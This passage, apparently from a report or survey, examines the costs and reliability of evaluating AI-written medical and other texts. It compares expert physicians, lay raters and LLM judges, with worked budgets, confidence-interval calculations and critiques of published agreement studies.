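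At the high end, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an oncologist at up to $500 an hour, citing earlier work. The source appears to be *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author. For that study, 13 oncologists spent over 130 hours labeling which path through the US lung cancer guidelines fitted each of 121 patients. At $500 an hour, that would come to at least $65,000.

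This figure is a plausible price for a scarce specialist hired through a company, but it is a poor guide to what a physician would charge to read a summary. The oncologists were working through patients' histories, not rating AI-written text. An outside contractor supplied the labels, so the price may include the contractor's costs and profit as well as the oncologists' pay.

Researchers who hire physicians directly have paid much less. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six physicians $25 an hour through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Their specialties included general medicine, surgery and radiology, and they had three to 15 years of experience with patients. The team checked their credentials as well as it could, but warns that some may have been outdated, overstated or false.

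An older project, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), paid three raters on Upwork a little over $3,700 in total to assess 150 samples of AI-written medical text. The reported times imply 100 to 138 hours of work, or about $27 to $37 an hour. The team would have hired more raters on a general crowdsourcing platform, but settled for three because specialized raters cost so much more.

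Some projects pay by the item. *ProMedical* (2026) paid ten licensed physicians, all with at least five years in practice, $4 for each case they judged, and describes this as well above the usual price for text annotation. At ten minutes a case, they would earn $24 an hour. To earn the $100 an hour that Prolific recommended for healthcare professionals, they would have to finish each case in 2.4 minutes. Paying by the item makes the budget predictable, but it also rewards raters for hurrying, which makes them likely to overlook omissions in the text.

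### A worked budget

Suppose a university hospital wants three physicians to rate each of 200 summaries, and each rating takes ten minutes, which is about how long Croxford and colleagues reported for a physician's review of a summary.

200 × 3 × 10 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

At $100 an hour the ratings cost $10,000. Prolific's academic fee of 33.3% would raise this to about $13,300.

The size of the study depends largely on the hourly rate. With $10,000 before fees, the hospital could buy 400 hours at the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid. At $500 an hour, it could buy 20 hours, enough for three specialists to rate 40 summaries.

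Published costs seldom cover everything around the ratings. If the three physicians each train for four hours, that adds 12 hours. If they disagree seriously about 40 summaries and a fourth physician spends ten minutes on each, that adds nearly seven more. The total is then about 119 hours, or about $15,800 with the platform fee, and this still leaves out the researchers' own time. All the figures for training and disagreements are invented, but the tasks are real:

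- **Recruitment.** Someone has to write the screening test, check licences and replace people who drop out. A licensed expert may also be the wrong one for a given text. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their field, and they skipped one, a summary of a credit agreement for a securities filing, 22% of the time.
- **Preparation and training.** Bologna and colleagues wrote two guides with definitions and examples, and ran two pilot studies before the main one.
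- **Checking and settling disagreements.** *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) is unusual in pricing this separately. Doctors answered questions about published trials for 58 cents each, and other workers checked the answers for 27 cents, which added almost half to the price of an answer. The doctors earned between about $14 and $19 an hour, so the proportion is more useful today than the prices.
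- **Ethics review.** Bologna and colleagues submitted their study to their university's review board, which decided that it needed no approval. An application like this costs little, but recruitment may have to wait for the answer.

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per summary means fewer summaries. The next table shows three ways to divide 600 ratings and the 95% margin of error each gives for the system's average score. The calculations use the variances from the earlier ICC example, 1.0 between texts and 0.5 from noise.

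| Summaries | Raters per summary | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±0.10 |
| 200 | 3 | ±0.15 |
| 60 | 10 | ±0.26 |

If the hospital only wants to know the average quality of its system, it should have each summary rated once. Extra raters make each score less noisy, but that doesn't make up for rating fewer summaries. With one rater each, however, the team can't measure agreement between physicians, and a single lenient physician could raise the average without anyone noticing. A reasonable compromise is to have 450 summaries rated once and another 50 rated by all three physicians, which also takes 600 ratings. If the hospital wants to identify individual unsafe summaries, more raters per summary are worth the money.

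### How small the studies are

Most published evaluations are smaller than this one. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 healthcare studies and found that most used 20 or fewer evaluators and assessed no more than 100 AI outputs.

Bologna and colleagues looked more narrowly at systems that answer clinical questions. The four earlier datasets they compared in detail had one, three, three and 15 raters. Of 14 studies with expert ratings, only one released the ratings and only four reported how well the experts agreed. For the other ten, readers can't tell whether a small panel's average reflects agreement or hides sharp disagreement.

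The rating forms are also often weak. Bologna and colleagues criticize recent medical benchmarks for using broad categories with little guidance on how to apply them. Forms like PDSQI-9, which its developers tested before others relied on it, are still the exception. When raters disagree on an untested form, researchers can't tell whether the texts were hard to judge or the questions were unclear.

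Low budgets also change who does the rating. Two medical summarization studies on adapting a model's vocabulary to medical terms recruited their raters on Prolific. One paid 30 participants, not all of them clinicians, £9 an hour, which is close to what Prolific recommends for ordinary participants and far below its rate for healthcare professionals. In the other, nine medical experts rated ten summaries each.

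The precision of such a study depends on the number of different summaries as well as the number of ratings. Nine experts who each read ten summaries produce 90 ratings, which cover 90 summaries if no two experts read the same one but only ten if they all read the same set. In the second case, the ratings give little information about how the system handles other patients. With the variances from the table above, they would estimate the system's average quality about as precisely as single ratings of 14 different summaries.

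Suppose a physician rates 30 summaries, each for a different patient, and finds 24 acceptable. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The system could plausibly produce unacceptable summaries for one patient in three, or for only one in ten.

Comparing two systems is harder still. If a second system gets 18 acceptable summaries out of 30, its rate is 60%, which is 20 percentage points below the first system's. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +43 points, so the second system might be slightly better. A study would need about 290 summaries from each system to detect a true difference between 80% and 70% four times out of five. Having both systems summarize the same patients' records can reduce that number, because some records are harder to summarize than others.

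Scores on a scale give somewhat more information. With a standard deviation of one point, 30 ratings estimate the average to within about 0.37 points. This can distinguish a poor system from a good one, but many published comparisons involve systems that differ by only a few tenths of a point.

Small studies are weakest on rare, serious errors. If none of 30 summaries contains a dangerous omission, such as the missing warfarin warning, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The calculation asks which error rate would leave 30 summaries clean 5% of the time:

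(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

With 200 clean summaries, the upper limit falls to 1.5%. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a week could still have up to 15 dangerous ones each week, so even the $10,000 study would leave a safety team unsure whether the summaries are safe. The calculation also assumes that the physician catches every dangerous omission.

### Rating only part of each answer

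Because budgets limit expert hours, several teams have tried to get more evaluation done in each hour. Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians could rate a few sentences of an answer instead of the whole text.

One study used 100 questions from patients and three answers to each, one by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it explained the risks. In one method, they rated the answer as a whole. In the other, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted one at a time, in the context of the full answer.

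Rating a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, compared with 460 seconds for rating it sentence by sentence. At $25 an hour, the cost per answer was $1.66 for whole-answer rating and $3.19 for sentence rating. Agreement on correctness was higher when sentences were rated, at 0.90 compared with 0.74. But agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, presumably because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone can still be useful in context. Agreement on risks was low with both methods.

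Bologna and colleagues measured agreement on correctness with Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, can be high when nearly all ratings fall in one category. The physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct, so they could have scored well on this measure while rarely agreeing on which ones were wrong.

The team then tested whether rating three sentences instead of six would be enough. Across the answers, scores from three sentences correlated at over 0.8 with scores from all six, and the team concluded that raters could do the job in half the time.

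That correlation is inflated because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of the sentences in an answer were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 3/6) with the average of all six. A fairer test would compare three sentences with the other three. The saving is also an estimate, since the team drew the smaller samples from ratings the physicians had already completed. A physician who rates only three sentences still has to read the question and enough of the answer to understand them, so the true saving is probably less than half.

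Partial rating can still work well for estimating how often a system's sentences are correct, but it is much less suitable for finding unsafe answers. If one of six sentences is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. If the answer leaves out a warning, raters have no sentence to highlight.

Which answers scored best also depended on whether raters judged whole texts or single sentences. Rated as whole texts, the physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Rated sentence by sentence, they scored 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who saw the whole text judged them less correct because they were brief. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have made a similar mistake. If so, judging whole texts, the cheaper method,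 is less reliable when the texts differ in length.

### Letting experts edit, and choosing what they rate

An LLM can also write a first draft for experts to correct. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to make a Japanese version of part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Many of the original criteria assumed foreign emergency numbers, drugs or insurance rules. GPT-5.5 proposed a version of each criterion adapted to Japan, with sources, and a physician then accepted the proposal, kept the plain translation, rewrote the criterion or deleted it.

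Five physicians shared the 80 conversations, with 10 to 20 each. They accepted the LLM's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch.

A physician who starts from a plausible draft may accept too much of it. To check for this, the team had two other physicians review each conversation without knowing the source of any criterion. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria. At least one of them objected to 14.1% of the plain translations, but to 5.0% of the LLM's proposals. This is good evidence that the drafts were sound, though reviewers who are given finished criteria are less likely to notice that one is missing.

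Hisada and colleagues saved time in this review as well by having the two physicians also judge whether an LLM's answer met each criterion while they were reviewing the conversation and its criteria. The team later used those verdicts to test its LLM judge. The physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

*Metric Match*, the source of the $500 figure, saves ratings by choosing which texts the experts see. It is meant for teams that want to know how well an LLM judge agrees with human raters but can afford only a few human ratings. The method works as follows:

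1. The judge and several other LLMs score every text.
2. The team calculates how well the judge agrees with the other LLMs across all the texts.
3. A program draws 20 random samples of the size that the team can afford, and keeps the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure.
4. Experts rate only the texts in that sample, and the team calculates how well the judge agrees with them.

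The method assumes that if a sample is typical for agreement between LLMs, it is also typical for agreement between the judge and the experts. Unell, Boneh and colleagues tested it on 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of medical texts and short stories. On average, it needed 32.5% fewer ratings than random selection to reach the same accuracy, or about 20 ratings instead of 30.

However, a team uses the method only once, and a single use came closer to the truth than random selection just 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest for very small samples and had mostly disappeared by 50 ratings. In the paper's example, the method saves $1,041.67 on a set of medical texts by requiring 25 fewer five-minute ratings at the oncologist's rate of $500 an hour. With physicians at $100 an hour, it would save $208.

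## Whether cheaper human raters can stand in for experts: comparison experiments

Lay raters cost less than experts and are much easier to find, so researchers have long tested whether they can do the same job. In the usual experiment, both groups rate the same texts, and researchers treat the experts' ratings as the standard.

### Early experiments with pooled ratings

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether several lay raters together could match one expert. They used the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect ten answers per item in five language tasks. For example, workers rated how much fear or joy a news headline expressed, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The 21,690 answers cost $25.82 in total.

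On the headlines, a single worker's ratings correlated less with the experts' ratings (0.43 on average) than another expert's did (0.58). Averaging several workers' ratings improved agreement, and four workers were enough on average to match one expert. The number varied by emotion, with anger taking two workers and surprise nine, while for fear even ten fell slightly short. In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president" a paragraph used. The majority choice differed from the expert label in only one of 177 examples, where the expert label was wrong.

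Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to come naturally to non-experts. People don't need training to tell that a headline is sad, so the figure of four workers per expert is weak evidence of how many would be needed to judge medical summaries.

Two years later, Gillick and Liu (2010) tried the approach on news summaries in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*. Experts had already scored 100-word summaries, each covering ten articles on one of 44 topics, on a scale from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu paid a total of $55 to have two Mechanical Turk workers rate each summary from eight of the systems.

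One of the eight systems copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest marks for language, which makes sense because a journalist had written the text. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first. But the workers gave it 7.06 and the experts' favourite 7.03, a difference too small to be meaningful, whereas the experts' scores for the same two systems differed by 1.5 points.

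The workers saw two expert-written reference summaries instead of the ten articles, which may have made it harder for them to judge content. They were also inconsistent, with two workers rating the same summary differing by 2.4 points on average. The team rejected nearly 30% of submissions because workers had finished them in under 25 seconds. Raising the pay from seven cents to ten made the work worse, perhaps because it attracted people who wanted to finish quickly. The experts weren't perfectly consistent either. When the same expert happened to score two identical summaries, the scores matched only about half the time.

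### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose each lay rater's score equals the expert's score plus two errors. One error, b, is the same for all lay raters. The other varies randomly from rater to rater, with a standard deviation of σ. For the average of n raters,

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Adding raters reduces only the random part of the error. If b is 1.5 points and σ is 2, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 2.5 points with one rater, 1.8 with four and 1.51 with 100. Paying for more than a few raters therefore reduces the error only slightly.

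Pooling worked for the headlines because some workers exaggerated anger and others understated it, so their errors mostly cancelled out. The workers who rated news summaries seem to have shared the same error, letting readable prose raise their scores for overall quality. Gillick and Liu therefore doubted that more workers would reproduce the experts' ranking. The warfarin summary from the first section is an extreme case, because adding lay raters won't help if none of them knows that the missing warning matters.

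Snow and colleagues also tried correcting workers' errors with a small set of expert labels. They weighted each worker's vote by how informative it had been on items with a known answer. The weight of a "yes" vote is

log [ P(worker answers yes, if the truth is yes) / P(worker answers yes, if the truth is no) ]

This correction raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It can even use a worker who is usually wrong, by counting that worker's votes in reverse. But it can't supply knowledge that a worker lacks. If a lay rater passes 95% of sound summaries and also 95% of those that omit a drug warning, the rater's approvals get a weight of log 1, or zero, and the team would still need an expert.

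### Better text makes the remaining errors harder to see

The case for lay raters weakened as machine-written text improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdsourced ratings of translations had used older, weaker systems. Anyone who speaks the language can spot an awkward sentence, but spotting a fluent mistranslation requires comparing it carefully with the original.

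In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in output from leading translation systems, in two language pairs and with the full document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from the one that crowd workers had produced for the same competition, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scores outperformed the crowd workers. Part of the difference between professionals and crowd workers may be due to the professionals' method of marking errors rather than their training.

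Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) found a similar result for stories when they compared Mechanical Turk workers with English teachers in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, only expert raters such as these teachers could tell human-written text from machine-written text. The workers' ratings improved when they saw a human-written story next to the machine's, which Karpinska and colleagues attribute to better calibration. This kind of help works when raters know what good writing looks like but are unsure how strictly to score it. It wouldn't help a lay rater who can't tell which of two medical summaries is safe.

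Karpinska and colleagues also reviewed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar text. The vast majority left out crucial details of how they had used Mechanical Turk, so readers can't judge whether the raters were suitable.

Lay raters judge some qualities better than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content, and that they have particular trouble judging whether a summary is useful or repeats itself. They can be adequate for judging other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

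### Lay graders and LLM judges against the same experts

Recent studies often add an LLM judge to the comparison. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a pilot with two groups of three lay graders. One group, administrative assistants, scored students' persuasive essays from 1 to 6. The other, research assistants with no more than introductory college biology, used checklists of up to 22 items to grade an LLM's answers to specialist biology questions.

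Error was the average distance from the expert score, as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.16 on the essays is about 0.8 of a point.

| | Student essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per lay grader | 47, all different | the same 48 |
| Lay graders' error | 0.159 | 0.187 |
| GPT-4.1's error | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| Error of the weakest LLM judge given the same rubric | 0.286 | 0.263 |
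| Cost of one lay grader | $300 | $240 |
| Cost of GPT-4.1 for the same texts | $0.19 | $0.16 |

GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts than the lay graders did on both tasks, but the weakest judges did considerably worse than the lay graders. All the models are now old, so a current judge would probably have a larger lead over the lay graders.

Six people are too few to show how lay graders perform in general. On the essays, GPT-4.1 had a statistically significant lead of about three percentage points, but Dev and colleagues give the lay graders' error as 0.159 in one table and 0.132 in another. On the biology answers, its lead fell from 5.3 points to 1.5 and was no longer significant once the team controlled for differences between individual graders. The team calculated that the biology sample could reliably detect only a gap of eight points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller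 one in either direction. The appendix's claim that GPT-4.1 "achieves equivalent accuracy" on biology is therefore too strong.

GPT-4.1's cost advantage over lay graders is much clearer. The lay graders earned $60 an hour, more than twice what Bologna and colleagues paid physicians, but paying them less would hardly change the conclusion. At the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends, plus its academic fee, one person would cost about $80 to grade the essays and $64 to grade the biology answers, still roughly 400 times the cost of GPT-4.1. The appendix gives 726 times for the essays, which doesn't match its own dollar figures. None of these figures includes the cost of the expert grades, which were needed to measure the accuracy of both the lay graders and GPT-4.1.

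Dev and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to replace or supplement lay graders in large evaluations. The pilot gives some support for this, but it doesn't show that either can replace an expert. Showing that would also require measuring one expert's error against the other experts, as in the headline study. A lay grader's error of 0.187 is quite good if a single biologist's score typically differs from the other biologists' average by 0.15, but poor if it typically differs by no more than 0.05.

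### Rare defects in customer-support notes

A comparison at Airbnb used many more texts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, tested a system that writes notes on conversations between customers and support agents. An expert auditor checked the notes for 522 cases. Human annotators checked the same notes three times, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o checked them once.

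Both reached at least 92.9% accuracy on every question, but nearly all the notes were good, so accuracy could be high even if they missed many defects. If the rare verdict is the one that reports a defect, the published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Defect in the notes | Cases with the defect | Found by annotators | Found by GPT-4o | Annotators' false alarms | GPT-4o's false alarms |
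|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue not covered | 27 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Agent's promise not captured | 12 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Untrue statement | 22 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 23 |

The annotators missed about half of the defects, and GPT-4o missed over a third. Approving every note would have been more accurate than either, at about 97% on promises and 95% on truthfulness.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge performed better, and it was about 15 times faster. But its lead on promises comes from only three cases. A majority of three human checks still missed eight of the 12 missing promises, as one would expect if the annotators shared a blind spot or a different idea of what counts as a promise. The standard also depends on one auditor's judgment, and a second auditor might have agreed with the annotators on some of the "misses".

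These annotators had detailed guidelines and were checking everyday conversations about bookings and refunds. If trained people overlook the omission of a promise to call a customer back, there is little reason to expect lay raters to notice when a text leaves out a drug interaction.

### When lay raters and experts prefer the same answers

Wang and colleagues asked users and therapists to rate answers to mental health questions. They recruited the therapists through mailing lists and personal contacts. For each question, participants saw one answer by a therapist and one by an LLM, but weren't told that some answers came from an LLM. Both groups rated the LLMs' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found the LLMs' answers more professionally acceptable.

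Users and therapists reached the same overall verdict, but that isn't enough to show that users could have replaced the therapists. Two groups can both prefer LLM answers on average and still disagree about which answers are bad, and with 23 therapists the team had too little data to compare the groups in detail.

The choice of questions also made agreement between the two groups more likely. People without training can judge whether an answer is clear or respectful, and the researchers had already checked that no answer contained harmful content. They didn't ask users whether an answer was professionally acceptable, which is where a therapist's training should matter most. The LLMs' answers were much longer than the therapists', which came from a public forum, so both groups may just have preferred fuller answers.

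About three-quarters of users still said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice given in therapy. A high rating for one written answer is only weak evidence that the advice would help a patient.

### Dividing the work so that lay raters suffice

Lay raters can be enough if experts have already made the decisions that need training. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, used this approach to test automated scoring of legal summaries. The underlying civil rights cases can run to dozens of court documents each, but the team's four undergraduates never had to read them. The work went as follows:

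1. Legal experts had already written a summary of each case for a public website whose readers are mostly not lawyers. Each summary took one to four hours.
2. Experts had also designed a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement.
3. The researchers went through the checklist with the students and explained the legal terms, such as "decree".
4. The students found each item in the expert-written summaries and marked the supporting text.
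5. For a sample of items, they judged whether an LLM's summary and the expert's gave the same information.

The students earned $18 an hour, and 160 hours of work cost about $3,000. The same hours would have cost $20,000 at $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues used to value most of their lawyers' time.

The three students agreed most when the task needed the least judgement. When they extracted items from the same summary, their results matched with an average score of 83.6 out of 100. Their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.57 when they classified how two single facts related, for example whether one contained the other, and only 0.32 when they judged how closely two summaries resembled each other in style.

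The extraction figure is probably too high. To save time, the students corrected a list that GPT-5 had already extracted, and three people who start from the same draft will tend to keep the same mistakes. Dou and colleagues later used the corrected lists to test five LLMs as extractors. GPT-5 came first, but some of its lead may come from having drafted the lists.

A checklist also limits what lay raters can notice. In this project, 78% of the expert-written summaries contained facts that did not fit any of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts each. The team had to add a separate step to capture them.

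The same division of labor could work for the warfarin patient. A physician reads the record once and lists what any good summary must contain, including the pharmacist's warning. A lay rater can then check each summary of that record against the list. The physician's work stays the same however many summaries there are, so the team saves more when it has more summaries to compare.

Suppose writing the checklist for each patient takes 30 minutes at $100 an hour, and a lay rater needs five minutes per summary at $12 an hour. Each patient then costs $50 plus $1 per summary. If a physician instead spends ten minutes rating each summary at the same $100 rate, each summary costs about $16.70. With these invented figures, the checklist is cheaper once a team compares at least four summaries of the same record. A hospital checking one summary for each of 1,000 patients would pay about three times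 as much with the checklist as with physician ratings.

### Raters who use AI themselves

Lay raters can now ask a chatbot to do the rating for them. Dev and colleagues write in their main text that the instructions discouraged outside resources such as web searches, but in the appendix they write that they neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of the internet or AI tools. If some graders used a chatbot, the pilot partly compared one LLM with another.

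In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they paid to shorten abstracts of medical papers had used an LLM. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a text classifier. In a follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about LLMs. Asking workers not to use them and blocking copy and paste roughly halved that share.

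Those estimates come from a time when far fewer people used chatbots, and they concern writing, not rating. AI use is harder to detect in ratings because a worker who copies a chatbot's score of 4 leaves no text to run a classifier on. Blocking copy and paste does little to stop someone who can photograph the screen. Ordinary attention checks don't help much either. Wang and colleagues inserted a question about the topic of the text, which catches people who aren't reading, but a chatbot would answer it easily. Researchers can look for implausibly fast ratings or have people work on a supervised video call, but supervision removes much of the savings from using lay raters.

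Copied ratings also make averaging less effective. If 30% of raters submit the same chatbot's score, 30% of the chatbot's error stays in the average however many people take part. The team would be paying human rates for ratings that an LLM judge could provide for a fraction of a cent each.

Verified experts can also use chatbots, and a licence check doesn't prevent this. If ratings copied from a chatbot are used as the standard for testing an LLM judge, the judge would look more accurate than it is, because it would partly be matching another LLM's ratings.

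## How closely LLM judges match experts: agreement studies

Researchers test whether an LLM judge can replace experts by having it rate texts that experts have already rated and measuring how closely the ratings match. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where agreement ranges from near-perfect to very little.

### Scoring hospital summaries

The 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues is a detailed test on the kind of text in the warfarin example. It reused the summaries and ratings from the development of PDSQI-9, the rating form with nine qualities. The work went as follows:

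1. LLMs summarized the notes from three to five earlier visits for each of 200 patients, for a physician about to see the patient.
2. Seven physicians scored the summaries with PDSQI-9, though not every physician scored all 200.
3. The team set aside 40 summaries for testing and used the other 160 to develop prompts, supply scored examples and train some of the smaller models.
4. Each judge scored every quality, using the same material as the physicians.
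5. The team ran each judge seven times on every test summary, took the median score, and compared it with the median of the physicians' scores.

The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. With five scored examples in its prompt, it reached an ICC of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), only slightly above the 0.803 it reached without them. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.762 without examples. GPT-4o reached 0.730 without examples and 0.698 with them. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332, and training it on the physicians' scores raised that to 0.560.

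The judge was somewhat lenient. Its median difference from the physicians was zero, but the middle half of the differences ranged from zero to one point higher. The ICC does not reflect this leniency because the team used the "consistency" version. If a hospital withheld every summary that the judge scored below 3, it would probably still release some that the physicians would have scored below 3.

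The confidence interval is also narrower than 40 summaries can support. With one score per summary, it would run from about 0.66 to 0.90, so the team presumably pooled the scores for different qualities as if each were a separate text. Pooling can also raise the ICC. For example, the physicians never gave the lowest score for comprehensibility, so a judge that always scores this quality high gets credit for agreeing with them, even if its scores don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

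### What the medians hide

The 0.818 describes how reliable the average of two scores would be, one being the physicians' median and the other the judge's. The agreement between the two scores themselves is lower:

r = ICC / (2 − ICC) = 0.818 / 1.182 ≈ 0.69

Another measure in the paper, Krippendorff's alpha, doesn't average the scores and gives almost the same value, 0.677.

One way to assess the 0.69 is to estimate how well another physician would have agreed with the panel. The physicians' ICC of 0.867 also describes an average. If that average covers seven physicians, two individual physicians agree at only about 0.48, and a single physician would agree with the whole panel at about 0.65. The judge therefore came about as close to the panel as another physician probably would. This estimate is rough because not every physician scored every summary, but it is better evidence for the judge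 than the 0.818.

By the same calculation, the judge's agreement with a single physician would be only about 0.51. A median removes much of the variation between individual physicians, so a judge tends to agree more closely with a panel's median than with the one physician who would otherwise have read the summary.

Taking the median can also discard the most important rating. Suppose seven physicians score the warfarin summary for thoroughness. Six overlook the missing warning and give the summary a 4, while one notices and gives it a 1. The median is 4, so a judge that also overlooks the omission and gives a 4 agrees perfectly with the panel.

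Croxford and colleagues also replaced each physician in turn with the judge, which didn't significantly change the panel's ICC. This is weak evidence that the judge can replace a physician, because six of the seven sets of scores stayed the same each time.

### A second task and a panel of models

o3-mini's ICC fell to 0.710 on a second task, in which a model lists a patient's current diagnoses from a progress note. This corresponds to an agreement of about 0.55 by the formula above. The 31 summaries came from another hospital's records. o3-mini also received the correct list of diagnoses, which it wouldn't have in daily use. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published ICC will hold for its own documents.

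The team also had several copies of a model discuss the scores. In the best version, one copy of o3-mini was supposed to score high, another to score low, and a third to decide. This panel had a lower ICC (0.768) than o3-mini alone and cost about three times as much. In one case, the physicians' median score for organization was 3, and o3-mini alone also gave a 3 because one statement was out of chronological order. In the panel, even the copy that was supposed to score low gave a 5, and the third copy accepted it. One advantage of the panel was that its errors fell more evenly above and below the physicians' scores.

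### Speed and price

With examples in its prompt, o3-mini took 22 seconds per summary and cost about 5 cents, including cloud fees. Physicians took about ten minutes, which Croxford and colleagues priced at $50, based on a consulting rate of $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, a physician's rating would cost $16.70, more than 300 times as much as o3-mini's. For the hospital in the earlier budget, having o3-mini judge all 200 summaries once would take about 73 minutes and cost $10, compared with $10,000 for ratings by three physicians. The paper lists the price of some models that hospitals can run themselves as zero, but that excludes the cost of hardware.

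These prices also exclude the cost of the expert ratings needed to test the judge. If all seven physicians had scored all 200 summaries, they would have produced 1,400 ratings in about 233 hours. A team that collected this many ratings would start to save money only after the judge had replaced about 1,400 more.

Checking individual facts can take even longer. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes VeriFact, a system that compares statements about hospital stays with the patient's record. Three clinicians needed 1,618 hours to label the 13,290 statements in its test set. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $162,000. But a team can reuse its expert ratings to test newer judges.

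### Agreement on yes-or-no criteria

A judge's decision is simpler when a rubric asks only whether an answer meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 30 such criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. For 250 of the cases, two groups of physicians decided which criteria the answers of 11 LLMs met. Each group made 82,500 decisions (250 × 11 × 30). The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45, mostly attending physicians, who are more senior.

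| Macro-F1 | With group 1 | With group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model, before training | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups' agreement averaged 0.772, so GPT-5.1 matched the physicians almost as closely as they matched each other. That is a modest standard, since random verdicts would score about 0.50 here and 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54.

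GPT-5.1 was stricter than the two groups, marking 36.9% of criteria as met compared with their 51.0% and 54.3%. These rates and the macro-F1 scores imply that the physicians agreed with about 90% of GPT-5.1's acceptances, but that it rejected 35% to 40% of the criteria they accepted. Its scores would therefore make nearly any system look worse than physicians think it is. Rankings were less affected, since GPT-5.1 and the trained judge agreed on four of the top five models. Because o3-mini was instead too lenient, a team needs to measure its own judge's bias before reporting absolute scores.

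The trained judge agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. A model trained on tens of thousands of physicians' decisions can learn their typical judgment without the occasional mistakes individual physicians make, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better judge than a physician.

The test was also easier than it may sound, because the judge had probably already seen the cases and their criteria. Physicians had rated answers by 23 LLMs on the same 250 cases, and Zheng and colleagues trained the judge on 12 of those LLMs and tested it on the other 11. They describe the 82,500 test decisions as held out from training because the judge hadn't seen answers by those 11 LLMs. A hospital that writes new criteria should expect lower agreement.

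### A judge for patients' questions

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used real exchanges between patients and an AI assistant. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 patients had sent the assistant 1,285 messages, mostly about preparing for surgery or recovering from it. Two physicians separately sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They then settled any disagreements, with a third physician if necessary.

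The judge went through the same decisions in order, with rules for borderline cases, examples and approved clinical guidance. The team had refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians invented and made no further changes before the test. The judge chose the same category as the physicians for 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

A safety team would mainly want to know how many bad responses the judge catches. The physicians found fault with 357 responses, of which the judge flagged 322 and missed 35. It also flagged 50 that the physicians considered correct. If physicians had read only the 372 flagged responses, they would have had 71% less to read but would not have seen the 35 faulty ones the judge missed.

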